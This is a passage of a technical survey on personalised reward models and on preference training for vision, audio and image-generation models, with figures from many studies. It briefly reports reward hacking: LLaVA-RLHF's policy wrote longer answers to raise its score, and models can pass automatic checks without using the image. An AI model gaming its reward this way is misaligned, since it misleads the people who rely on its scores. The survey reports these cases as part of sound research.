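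This takes preferences from a great many users, so Singh and colleagues used language models to generate more than a million preferences. To vary the answers, they had a model list different viewpoints on each question and write one answer per viewpoint, much as Zhang and colleagues did for Community Alignment. To make the simulated users consistent, they added details to a persona whenever it didn't determine a choice. This reduced the average entropy of a persona's choices from 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss, to 0.13. An entropy of 0.13 is about what results from giving the same answer 97% of the time.

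An AI judge that knew each persona compared FSPO's answers with those of the original model, an off-the-shelf Llama 3.2 chat model. It preferred FSPO's answers 87% of the time on average across tests on reviews, explanations for different levels of education, and general questions. On general questions, FSPO won 82.6% of comparisons when it used only the examples of a user's choices, and 90.3% when it first wrote a description of the user. The original model won 90.9% when it was given the persona's true description, so the choices revealed nearly everything about these simulated users that mattered to the judge.

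The researchers then recruited 50 real people, evenly split by gender and continent. Participants expressed their own preferences instead of playing a persona, both when making the example choices and when comparing answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on the same varied viewpoints 72.3% of the time. The paper's 70% figure for real users comes from these two results.

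This is stronger evidence than accuracy at predicting recorded choices, because people judged new answers written for them. But it doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalisation. Preference training on the simulated users' choices could improve answers for everyone, and neither model compared with FSPO in the human study had it. In the simulated test on general questions, a model with such training beat the original model 72.4% of the time, apparently without seeing each new user's examples. So FSPO might have won many of the human comparisons by writing better answers for anyone. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the same model either the participant's own example choices or a stranger's. The questions were also mostly about hobbies, travel and similar recommendations, because Singh and colleagues avoided politics and values.

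### Describing the user in words

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for turning a user's choices between answers into text. A language model generates possible explanations for the user's choices, and the system discards those that lead to wrong predictions. It repeats this ten times with different subsets of the choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts choices set aside for testing. The model then condenses that set into a short profile, and the system selects the user's most informative past choices to include as examples with the profile.

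Most users in the tests had between 5 and 15 choices, so the check on the explanations is weak. If the system held back three choices to test an explanation, a useless one would predict all three correctly one time in eight. With ten independent useless explanations, at least one would predict all three 74% of the time.

Ryan and colleagues tested the prompts on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. They gave the prompts to a language model acting as a judge and had it predict each user's choices. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama as judge, accuracy was 62.0% on Chatbot Arena, 4.4 points better than the best judge without the prompts, and up to 57.8% on PRISM, 3.4 points better. Each extra choice from a Chatbot Arena user added about 0.8 points to accuracy.

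Most of the improvement came from the examples. With that model, the examples alone scored 62.0% on Chatbot Arena, the same as the examples and profile together. The profile alone scored 53.7%, below the 56.7% of a judge given no information about the user. Smaller models did benefit from profiles when a larger model had helped refine the instructions for writing them.

The profiles were also not very distinctive. PRISM's participants had said at the outset what they wanted from a chatbot, so Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the profiles matched these statements. The best profiles matched their own user's statement 56.1% of the time and a random user's 46–47% of the time. Much of the profiles' content, such as a liking for clear and accurate answers, would fit almost anyone.

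AlignX, a dataset of more than a million personalised preference examples released in 2025, supports a related design. A model can read a user's past behaviour directly, or first turn it into a list of preferences on named dimensions and answer from that list, which the user can check.

### Asking about values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh ask people about their values instead of using their choices. They build each person's profile from a standard 57-question survey that measures 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and caring for others. Each score $u_v$ measures how much a person prioritises value $v$ compared with their own average. For each question, a language model rates the relevance $r_v$ of each value as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system picks the two values with the highest products $u_v r_v$.

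Suppose a user asks whether to accept a promotion that means moving away from an elderly parent. Achievement and caring each get a relevance of 1, and personal security gets 0.5. If the user's scores are 0.4 for achievement, 0.9 for caring and 1.2 for security, multiplying relevance by score gives 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6. The system instructs the model to emphasise caring and security. It omits achievement, although the user values it more than average and it is central to the question, so the answer could leave out a consideration the user needs.

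Developers can also combine the prompt with changes to the model. Activation steering adds a stored direction for each value to the model's internal state as it generates text. Developers can instead train one small adapter per value with DPO and combine the relevant ones. All users share the same directions or adapters, so adding a user requires no further training.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this with 152 value profiles from real people and 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. Choosing the relevant values worked better than giving the model the full profile or the person's demographic details. Combining the adapters with the prompt worked best. Values such as power and achievement were the hardest to bring out.

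These results measure which values the answers expressed, but the participants did not say whether they liked the answers. There is reason to doubt that they would, because in PRISM people's survey responses were only weakly linked to the reasons they later gave for their choices. A value profile is most likely to help with personal advice. In a sample of real chatbot requests, a quarter of the requests for such advice involved a conflict between values.

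### Three tests on the same participants

Three of the papers tested personal reward models on PRISM, and all three included variational preference learning and a generic baseline. The table shows how often each model predicted a participant's choice.

| Test | Generic reward model | Variational preference learning | LoRe | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | 64.3% | 58.2% | – | 63.1% |
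| Cai and colleagues | 64.4% | 64.3% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.1% | 59.2% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

The tests used different base models and different selections of PRISM's data, so results can be meaningfully compared only within a row. Ryan and colleagues mostly kept pairs on which several AI judges disagreed, and trained their generic model on more data than the earlier personal methods used.

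Even so, variational preference learning never beat the generic model, and the largest gain in any row is 1.7 points. Results with simulated users varied much more. Variational preference learning gained 29 points in Poddar and colleagues' UltraFeedback test with Llama 2, but it and LoRe both did worse than the generic model on PersonalLLM. Real people share many preferences, make inconsistent choices and don't fall into a few distinct types, so a generic model trained on thousands of their choices is hard to beat with a handful of choices from one person.

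### What each method needs and stores

| Method | Input from a new user in the tests | Kept for each user | Fitting a new user | Readable by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning | 2–8 choices | A vector | One pass through an encoder | No |
| LoRe | 1–9 choices on PRISM | A few weights | Gradient descent | Only as numbers |
| Variational Reward Factorization | 1–9 choices on PRISM | A few weights | One pass through an encoder | Only as numbers |
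| Meta Reward Modeling | A few conversations, or 50 choices | Two weights | One gradient step | Only as numbers |
| FSPO | 4 or 8 choices in the review task | The choices | None | Yes |
| SynthesizeMe | Usually 5–15 choices | A profile and examples | Repeated calls to a language model | Yes |
| Value profiles | 57 survey answers | 19 scores | Scoring the survey | Yes |

Storage is rarely an obstacle. Two weights for each of a million users would fit in about 8 megabytes. Storing a profile or examples as text takes more space and makes every request longer, since the model has to process that text again each time.

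A readable profile is useful mainly if the user can also correct it. With value profiles, a user can do this by raising or lowering a named score. With SynthesizeMe, a user who no longer wants long answers could delete the sentence that says they prefer them, but the accompanying examples might still show them choosing long answers. The examples influenced the 70-billion-parameter model's predictions more than the profile did, so the edit might change very little. A system that lets people edit their profiles should therefore also remove the choices that contradict the edit. Users of a hidden vector can correct it only by supplying more choices. The weights in LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling are visible, but they apply to functions that are learned in training and have no names.

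### Privacy and federated training

The most readable profiles reveal the most if they leak, because anyone can understand a sentence about someone's divorce or religion. Vectors and weights mean little without the model they belong to, but they are not anonymous, since anyone who has the model can use them to predict what the user would choose. Cai and colleagues also warn that a model may memorise private details from people's feedback even after developers remove the user IDs. Deleting a user's profile doesn't remove what the shared component learned from that person.

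Federated training can keep the raw choices off the company's servers. Each user's phone downloads the shared model, trains it briefly on that user's choices and sends back only the changes to its parameters. The server averages the changes from many phones and repeats the process. This suits methods that keep a small, separate set of parameters for each user. With LoRe or Meta Reward Modeling, the phones could help train the shared reward functions while each user's weights stay on the device. The phone could also use those weights to choose between several answers from the server, without sending the weights back.

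The main experiments on these methods did not use federated training, which would involve some compromises. Parameter changes can reveal parts of the data that produced them, so the server should have access only to averages over many users. But Meta Reward Modeling was most accurate when each update used two users, and its accuracy fell steadily as that number grew. SynthesizeMe would need either a capable language model on the phone or to send the user's choices to a server.

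## Training experiments: models that answer about images, video and sound

A vision-language model shown a photograph of an empty street will sometimes describe people walking along it, because streets and people appear together so often in its training data. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) measured this tendency by taking the ten most common objects in each of four kinds of scene and checking how often models mentioned them when they were absent. For living-room objects such as books and remote controls, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate was 25.2% across all test images and 41.8% for images of living rooms. For GPT-4V, one of the strongest models at the time, the rates were 8.2% and 19.4%.

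Some hallucinations are failures of perception, which better encoders would reduce. But instruction tuning also often teaches models to guess at what they can't make out, rather than say that they can't. Suppose the person writing a training answer can read the label on a bottle, but the model's encoder blurs it. A model trained to imitate this answer learns to name brands it can't see. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave this as a reason to treat hallucination as an alignment problem. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so it can reward the model for expressing uncertainty.

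The early training data made the problem worse. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's practice conversations from captions and object positions, and some of the conversations didn't match the pictures. Developers also commonly cropped training images at random to add variety, which can remove an object that the accompanying text still mentions.

### Giving the reward model facts about the image

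Sun and colleagues built LLaVA-RLHF, the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. They spent $3,000 to collect 10,000 human comparisons of answers about images. Annotators chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only to break ties.

Ordinary RLHF on these comparisons led to reward hacking. The reward model started from the same kind of imperfect vision-language model as the policy, so it missed many hallucinations, and the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer answers. Sun and colleagues gave the reward model, but not the policy, extra facts such as five captions that people had written for the photograph. If an answer mentioned a dog and none of the captions did, the reward model could use the mismatch to lower the answer's score. The researchers also penalised long answers, and wrong answers to questions with a known solution.

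They tested the models on LLaVA-Bench, which covers general conversation about images, and on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test they had created. GPT-4 marked both. For the policy with 7 billion parameters, ordinary RLHF raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 86.3 to 93.4 but left the MMHal-Bench score at 1.8 out of 6. The version with added facts and penalties scored 94.1 and 2.1. Most of the improvement in general conversation therefore came without a measurable reduction in hallucination.

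One of the answers Sun and colleagues chose to illustrate their success shows why. The reference answer, based on the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas", is that the photograph shows an airport in Houston. LLaVA-RLHF answered that it shows the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport, although Houston has another large airport. This answer looks more helpful because it is more specific, but the reference answer doesn't support the added details.

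### Correcting the faulty words

Long answers are also hard for people to compare. One answer may get the number of chairs wrong and the other the position of the lamp, and a ranking doesn't show which words were wrong. For RLHF-V, annotators rewrote only the hallucinated parts of about 1,400 answers, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Each original and its corrected version form a preference pair that differs in little except the facts, so there are fewer irrelevant differences in style for the model to learn.

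Yu and colleagues then trained the model with a version of DPO that gives corrected words more weight. Write $y_c$ for the corrected tokens in an answer and $y_u$ for the unchanged ones. The method replaces the answer's usual log-probability with

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|$$

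where $x$ includes the image and $\gamma$ was 5. If 5 of an answer's 60 tokens are corrections, their share of the total weight rises from 8% to 31%.

Human judges checked the answers to 146 questions. The share of answers containing any hallucination fell from 74.7% for the starting model, Muffin, to 55.5%. The paper's headline reduction of 34.8% covers only answers with hallucinated objects, whose share fell from 33.6% to 21.9%.

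Half of the overall improvement came from fine-tuning Muffin on an older set of human-labelled questions about images, not from preferences. That step reduced the overall hallucination rate to 65.1%, although it didn't reduce hallucinated objects. Adding the corrections with ordinary DPO lowered the overall rate to 57.5%, and putting extra weight on the corrected words lowered it by another two points, or about three answers out of 146. The evidence for collecting corrections is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the extra weight. In the same model, it also took about ten times as many rankings from LLaVA-RLHF to reduce hallucination as much as 200 corrections did.

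Yu and colleagues concluded that the model had become more trustworthy without becoming less helpful. The scores GPT-4 gave the model only partly support this. They rose from 89.3 to 93.1 for conversation, but fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning.

### Preference training that ignores the image

Even accurate labels don't ensure that a model learns to use the picture. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs about images. They then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images did as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. This means that whatever DPO taught the models didn't depend on the pictures. It doesn't mean that the models had lost the ability to use images, since both still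 received them during the test.

If the chosen answers tend to be more cautious, for example, the model can reduce the loss by becoming more cautious about every image. To prevent this, mDPO adds a second comparison, in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. Let $I$ be the true image, $I'$ a damaged copy and

$$r(I,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I, x)}$$

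the reward implied by the policy. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I',x,y_w)\big)$$

Suppose a photograph shows an empty street and someone asks who is crossing it. The chosen answer is "nobody", and the rejected answer is "a woman with a handbag". The damaged copy of the photograph shows too little of the street to tell whether anyone is crossing. The table compares a policy that has learned to answer "nobody" regardless of the picture with one that has learned to check it.

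| | Ignores the image | Uses the image |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for "nobody", true image | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for "a woman", true image | −1 | −1 |
| Reward for "nobody", damaged image | 1 | −1 |
| Answer loss | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Image loss | 0.69 | 0.13 |

Ordinary DPO uses only the answer loss, so it can't distinguish the two policies. The image loss penalises the first one.

The full method has a third term, because DPO can also make good answers less likely. A reward of −1 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one would give the same answer loss of 0.13, even though the chosen answer had become less probable than before training. The third term, $-\log \sigma(r(I,x,y_w))$, discourages this. It rises from 0.31 when the chosen answer's reward is 1 to 1.31 when that reward is −1.

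Bunny hallucinated in 42% of its MMHal-Bench answers after training with mDPO, compared with 56% after ordinary DPO and 58% before either. Removing the image loss from mDPO raised the rate to 53%. On Object HalBench, a test of image descriptions, 27.0% of descriptions included an invented object after mDPO, compared with 44.3% after DPO. Human experts judged mDPO's answers at least as good as DPO's on 89% of the MMHal-Bench questions.

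About half of Bunny's gain in overall score over ordinary DPO came from questions about things that aren't in the picture. These make up only 12 of the 96 questions, but checking the image helps a model most on them. Bunny also avoided some errors by leaving more out of its descriptions. On AMBER, a third test, it mentioned 67.4% of the objects present, down from 75.6%.

Random cropping was the most effective way to damage the image. Replacing the photograph with an unrelated one raised the Object HalBench rate from 27.0% to 40.7%, probably because a model can reject an unrelated image without using its details. Cropping may allow a shortcut too, if the model learns to recognise cropped pictures instead of checking the answer against them. CHiP, a later method described in Yu and colleagues' survey of multimodal alignment, also adds noise to images or rotates them. Varying the damage should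 make such shortcuts harder to learn.

### Human judgements on a larger scale

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether preference training could improve vision-language models generally instead of only reducing hallucination. They selected about 30,000 questions from a pool of 10 million and had strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer them. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked them and explained the rankings. Questions that needed long answers took more than eight minutes each on average. If all the answers to a question were equally bad, annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they added errors to one. This produced more than 120,000 ranked pairs.

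The explanations made it possible to train a new kind of reward model, which writes a critique of an answer and then uses it to score the answer. The annotators' notes were too brief to be good training examples, so Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to expand them without adding new claims. A conventional reward model put all of a question's answers in the right order about half the time. Training on the original notes improved this accuracy by 5%, and training on the expanded ones by 17%. When the researchers gave the model the human critique directly, accuracy reached about 90%. This suggests that finding an answer's faults is harder than using them to score it, although some human critiques may have given away which answer was better.

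Zhang and colleagues also used the reward model to adjust DPO. If it scores the chosen answer $\delta$ higher than the rejected one, the pair's $\beta$ becomes

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

where $w$ and $k$ are constants. With $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and $w = 0.5$, for example, $\beta$ would rise from 0.1 for a tie towards 0.15 for a very clear preference. Clearer pairs thus get more influence, up to a limit.

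The abstract reports that one model, LLaVA-OneVision with 7 billion parameters, improved by 19.5% in conversation and 60% in safety. The average improvements across the models tested were 11% and 57%. Gains in other areas were smaller. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely changed on questions about documents and charts, and fell slightly on high-resolution images.

Its hallucination results also depend on the measure. The average MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.5%. The score also reflects how informative the answers are, so they must have improved in other ways.

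### What hallucination tests and AI judges can measure

MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so a hallucination rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. LLaVA-1.5's rate was 57% before mDPO training and 54% after, a difference too small to show an improvement on this test alone. The evidence for mDPO is stronger because two larger benchmarks, Object HalBench and AMBER, also show less hallucination.

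Researchers also disagree about whether the judge is reliable. GPT-4 originally graded MMHal-Bench answers without seeing the images, using object labels and a human reference answer. Sun and colleagues found that it agreed with people 94% of the time about whether an answer contained a hallucination. But Yu and colleagues, working on RLHF-V, found GPT-4 unreliable because the labels were incomplete, so they used human judges instead.

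Sun and colleagues' choice of questions may explain part of this disagreement. They selected questions that made one version of LLaVA hallucinate, then included that model's answers in the 94% test. A judge that always reported a hallucination would have been right about nearly all of those answers. High agreement on a weak model's answers doesn't show that a judge can do the harder task of finding the few errors in a good model's answers.

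Tests that count invented objects don't need a judge, but they cover a narrower range of errors. Object HalBench compares the objects in a description with a list of those in the picture, so it can catch an invented dog but not a real dog that the description puts in the wrong place. A model can also score well by mentioning very little, which is why AMBER's measure of coverage is useful. Sun and colleagues likewise warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, and recommend using it alongside a test of helpfulness.

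A judge that can see the image solves only some of these problems. It may share the tendency to expect people in a street, and so accept the same mistake. GPT-4V's own answers contained hallucinations 45.9% of the time in the human evaluation for RLHF-V. Checking a claim is usually easier than writing an accurate description, and newer judges are better, but an AI judge and the model it evaluates could still agree because they make the same errors. AI judges are most useful for comparing many versions of a model cheaply. People still need to check at least a sample of a model's answers against the images to establish how often it hallucinates.

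### How developers train these models in 2026

Human judgements about images are expensive, and *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) notes that very few good multimodal reward models are public. Developers have therefore turned to questions whose answers a program can check. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes this approach in detail. The model has 30 billion parameters, takes in text, images, video and sound, and answers in text.

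NVIDIA began with a trained language model and added the other inputs in seven stages of supervised training. The first trained only the projection that connects the image encoder to the language model, and the second trained the encoder and language model on images and text. The next two did the same for the audio projection and encoder, with the language model frozen. The fifth stage trained everything together, and the last two extended the model to longer recordings and documents. Introducing the inputs gradually reduces the risk that the model will lose its earlier abilities. Five stages of preference training and reinforcement learning followed:

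| Stage | Material | Basis for the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Preference optimisation | Questions about images | Whether the model's answer was correct |
| Text, first round | Text | Checkable answers and human feedback |
| Images | Charts, mathematics, puzzles, general questions and screenshots | Automatic checks |
| All inputs | About 120,000 questions using text, images, video and sound | Automatic checks |
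| Text, second round | Text | Checkable answers and human feedback |

The first stage uses a DPO loss, with preferences based on whether answers are correct rather than on which ones people liked more. NVIDIA generated several answers to each question and labelled the correct ones as positive and the wrong ones as negative. In the later stages, programs compare the final answer with a known one, test whether two formulas are equivalent, or measure how close a predicted mouse click is to its target. For transcribed speech, the reward is one minus the word error rate, so a transcript with one error in ten words scores 0.9.

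These checks cover only the final answer, so a model can earn the reward without using the image. NVIDIA filtered most of the questions for the all-inputs stage, keeping those that the starting model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so this filter doesn't exclude questions that the model answers by guessing. About 4,000 unanswerable or mismatched examples counter this by training the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient.

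Nemotron 3 Nano Omni scores better than its predecessor on most of NVIDIA's visual tests. The two models differ in language model, data and design as well as preference training, so the comparison doesn't show what the preference training contributed. The main tests mostly cover reasoning, documents, screens and video, and none is primarily a hallucination test.

A different line of work keeps human preferences and tries to get more out of each one. Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, published in October, start with two copies of the same vision-language model, a Generator and a Critic, and train them together on questions about images:

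1. The Critic reads two answers, writes a critique and picks the one it expects people to prefer.
2. The Generator reads the critique, writes its own and makes its own pick.
3. The Critic reads the Generator's critique and picks again.
4. If the Generator's pick and the Critic's second pick both match the human label, the Generator writes an improved version of the preferred answer.
5. The Critic compares the new answer with the old one without being told which is which, and the Generator earns a reward if the new one wins.

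Correct picks also earn rewards, with a bonus if the discussion corrects the Critic's initial mistake and a penalty if it misleads the Critic. Training used 39,369 human preference pairs, roughly a quarter of them about safety.

Zou and colleagues tested their method, PrefMind, on models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and it raised the average over eight measures by 2.4, 2.4 and 3.5 points respectively. PrefMind had the best average of the methods tested on the two larger models, but on the smallest it trailed DPO and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Nearly half of the largest model's gain came from a single safety test. GPT-4.1 graded the tests that needed a judge, and none of the eight measures is a dedicated hallucination rate. The results therefore show better-rated answers but don't establish that the model hallucinates less.

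The experiment also measures judging answers separately from writing them. Among models with 4 billion parameters, those trained by GRPO or PPO, another standard method, predicted human preferences better than PrefMind but gained less on the writing tests. Discussion didn't always help, since the Critic's second picks were less accurate than its first during training. Using one model for both roles raised the writing average by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.4 for two separate models, so using separate models seems to help even though the discussion is imperfect.

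### Video and the order of events

In An and colleagues' table of recent multimodal models, all eight of the 2026 models that answer only in text accept video, and three also accept sound. A clip of a woman putting a cup into a cupboard contains nearly the same images as a clip of her taking it out, so a model can recognise every object in a video and still get the order of events wrong. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, this makes hallucination a greater risk in video than in still images, although DPO-based methods have reduced it.

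MM-RLHF included 4,235 questions about video. To choose a varied set, Zhang and colleagues represented each clip by its first frame, so the selection couldn't distinguish clips that began alike but ended differently. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model's score for conversation about videos rose from 2.87 to 3.22. Its accuracy without subtitles on Video-MME, a multiple-choice test of video understanding, barely changed, from 58.29% to 58.33%. The training evidently made the model's answers about videos more appealing, but there is little sign that the model understood the videos better.

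A model may see much less of a video than the annotator does. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni was trained on at most 256 frames per video, which for a 20-minute video is about one frame every five seconds if they are evenly spaced. If a car runs a red light between two of these frames, an annotator who watched the clip will prefer the answer that mentions it. The model can't have seen the event, so training on that preference teaches it to guess, as in the example of the unreadable bottle label. Having annotators judge answers using only the sampled frames would avoid this problem.

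The image loss in mDPO could be adapted to video by pairing the correct answer with the same clip played in the wrong order. A model that scored the answer equally highly for the original and reordered clips would not be using the order of events. This would work only for questions whose answer depends on that order, and not, for example, for a question about whether a car is parked.

### Tone of voice and other sounds

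Speech contains words, so a model can often answer a question about a recording as if it had read a transcript. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists what this leaves out: intonation, emotion, people talking over one another and background sounds. For example, "That's just great" can be sincere or sarcastic, and a transcript may not show which. A model that relies on the words will choose the more likely meaning, just as a model might assume that a street in a photo has people in it without checking the image.

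Guo and colleagues name a shortage of reasoning data that depends on the sound itself as one of the main obstacles. NVIDIA's training data shows how the shortage arises. For part of it, one model captioned the recordings and a text-only model turned the captions into questions and answers. The text-only model could not hear the recordings, just as the model that wrote LLaVA's first conversations could not see the images, so sarcasm could enter the data only if the caption mentioned it. NVIDIA produced other examples by converting written requests into synthetic speech, whose tone may carry little information beyond the words.

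The rewards have a similar limit. Only about 8,000 of the roughly 120,000 questions in NVIDIA's all-inputs stage were purely about audio, and nearly half of those were transcription. A perfect transcript earns the full reward whether or not the model noticed that the speaker was crying. Preference pairs could fill this gap if both answers quoted the words correctly and only one described the tone correctly. To check that a model had used the sound, researchers could then have an actor record the same sentence in two tones and see whether the answer changed. (Training a model to speak in a suitable tone is a separate problem.)

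Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make up for a model's poor audio perception. Guo and colleagues describe an early experiment in which prompting audio models to reason step by step helped with easy and medium questions but sometimes confused them on hard ones.

### When sound and picture disagree

Models that take in several kinds of input also have trouble selecting which to rely on. An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, found that such models could often identify a sound when asked about it directly, yet failed to use it in a question that also involved a picture. As the researchers added more kinds of input, accuracy fell sharply on the combined questions but held up on the direct ones.

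To investigate, they measured how closely each piece of sound or video matched the model's answer internally. If $h_j$ is the model's internal vector for piece $j$ of the input and $g_k$ its vector for token $k$ of the answer, the score is

$$s_j = \max_k \cos(h_j, g_k)$$

Hiding pieces of the input had little effect on the model's ability to identify what was there. It did much more damage to answers that needed the information, especially when the hidden pieces had high scores. The models also attended far more to text than to sound or video, even when the researchers inserted text unrelated to the question.

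Performance improved by 7.29% across seven models, without any training, when each model first described the input it tends to neglect, such as the sound, and then answered with both the description and the original recording available. The description puts the information into the form that the model uses most readily. But the model would use a mistaken description just as readily, so this method works best when the model perceives the input correctly and fails to use it.

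A model that uses both picture and sound also has to handle conflicts between them, as when a man in a video smiles while his voice shakes. If the user asks what his expression is, the model should rely on the picture. If the user asks how he sounds, it should rely on the recording. If the user asks how he feels, a good answer mentions both and admits some doubt. A model trained to abstain whenever its inputs conflict would wrongly decline to answer the first two questions. A single preference label is also too coarse for training, because it doesn't show whether the preferred answer was better about the face or the voice. Annotators could instead check each claim against the input it depends on, much as they corrected individual phrases for RLHF-V.

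## Training experiments: models that generate images, video and speech

DPO and reinforcement learning both need the probability of a finished output, which is hard to compute for most image and video generators. A diffusion model reaches a finished picture through many partly denoised ones, and countless paths lead to the same picture, so its exact probability would be a sum over all of them. It is also hard to assign credit to individual steps, because a generator may take 40 denoising steps but the reward model scores only the result. If the picture shows a dog with five legs, a low score doesn't show which step drew the extra leg.

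### Weighted images and ImageReward

The earliest methods did without the missing probability. In 2023 Kimin Lee and colleagues had people judge generated images, fitted a reward model to the judgements, and continued the generator's ordinary training with each image's loss multiplied by its reward:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\; r(x_0, c)\, \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$$

Here $x_0$ is the image, $c$ the prompt, $x_t$ the image with noise $\epsilon$ added, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of that noise. An image with a reward of 0.9 has nine times the influence of one with a reward of 0.1. But training still makes the model slightly more likely to generate images like the second one, however bad it is.

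ImageReward, from the same year, is a reward model that predicts how much people will like an image made for a given prompt. Its makers also used it to train generators directly. Because the reward model is a neural network, a computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score (the gradient) and, from that, how to adjust the generator's parameters. This is efficient, but it rules out rewards that have no gradient, such as a count of the objects in the picture. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *DanceGRPO* that the method also takes a great deal of memory for video.

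*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats denoising as a series of decisions. Each step of a diffusion model draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a normal distribution with a known centre, so the probability of a single step is easy to compute, unlike that of the finished picture. Reinforcement learning can then make the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. According to Xue and colleagues, such methods were stable only on small sets of prompts, typically fewer than 100.

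### DPO with denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace, Dang and colleagues introduced, needs only pairs of pictures and a record of which one people preferred. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) and *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, give the main steps of the derivation:

1. Apply the DPO loss to the whole denoising path instead of the finished picture. The path's probability is a product of single steps, each of which is computable.
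2. Nobody can easily sample the paths by which the model would have reached a given picture, so add noise to the picture directly and use the result as a substitute.
3. Move the average over steps outside the $-\log\sigma$. By Jensen's inequality this gives an upper bound on the original loss, and training can then work on one randomly chosen step at a time.
4. Replace each step's log-probability with a squared error.

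The last step works because the logarithm of a normal density is, apart from a constant, minus the squared distance from its centre. The constants cancel when the policy is compared with the reference model. Write $e_\theta = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$ for the policy's denoising error and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's, with $w$ for the preferred picture and $l$ for the rejected one. The loss becomes

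$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(-\beta T \omega_t \big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\omega_t$ a weight that depends on the noise level. The policy thus learns to denoise the preferred picture better than the reference model does, relative to the rejected one.

Suppose the reference model's error is 0.10 on both pictures and $\beta T \omega_t$ is 50. If training lowers the error on the preferred picture to 0.09 and raises it on the rejected one to 0.11, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. Errors of 0.12 and 0.14 would give the same loss, even though the model would have become worse at producing both pictures. This is the image version of the weakness that the third term in mDPO's loss is meant to correct.

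In the one direct comparison, Diffusion-DPO's approach did poorly. Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image generator, in four ways and scored the results with HPS, the reward model trained on the Human Preference Dataset. An online version of DPO, which ranks newly generated pictures, raised the score only from 0.239 to 0.241. The 2023 reinforcement learning method reached 0.297, ImageReward's gradient method 0.357, and their own method 0.365. They ran the rival methods themselves, and people might not see differences of the same size as those in the HPS scores. Most production systems at the time still relied on DPO or on gradients from a reward model, because reinforcement learning had been too unstable at scale.

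### Adding randomness so that pictures can compete

Many newer generators use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In training, a developer mixes a picture with noise, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, and the network learns the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$, which points from the picture to the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and follows the velocity backwards. This process is normally deterministic, so the same prompt and starting noise give the same picture. That makes reinforcement learning hard to apply, because it needs alternatives to compare and a usable probability for each step.

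In May 2025 Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue and colleagues published essentially the same solution, which is to add randomness to each step. For a step of length $h$, the *Flow-GRPO* rule is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta - \frac{\sigma_t^2 h}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;\xi, \qquad \hat\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$$

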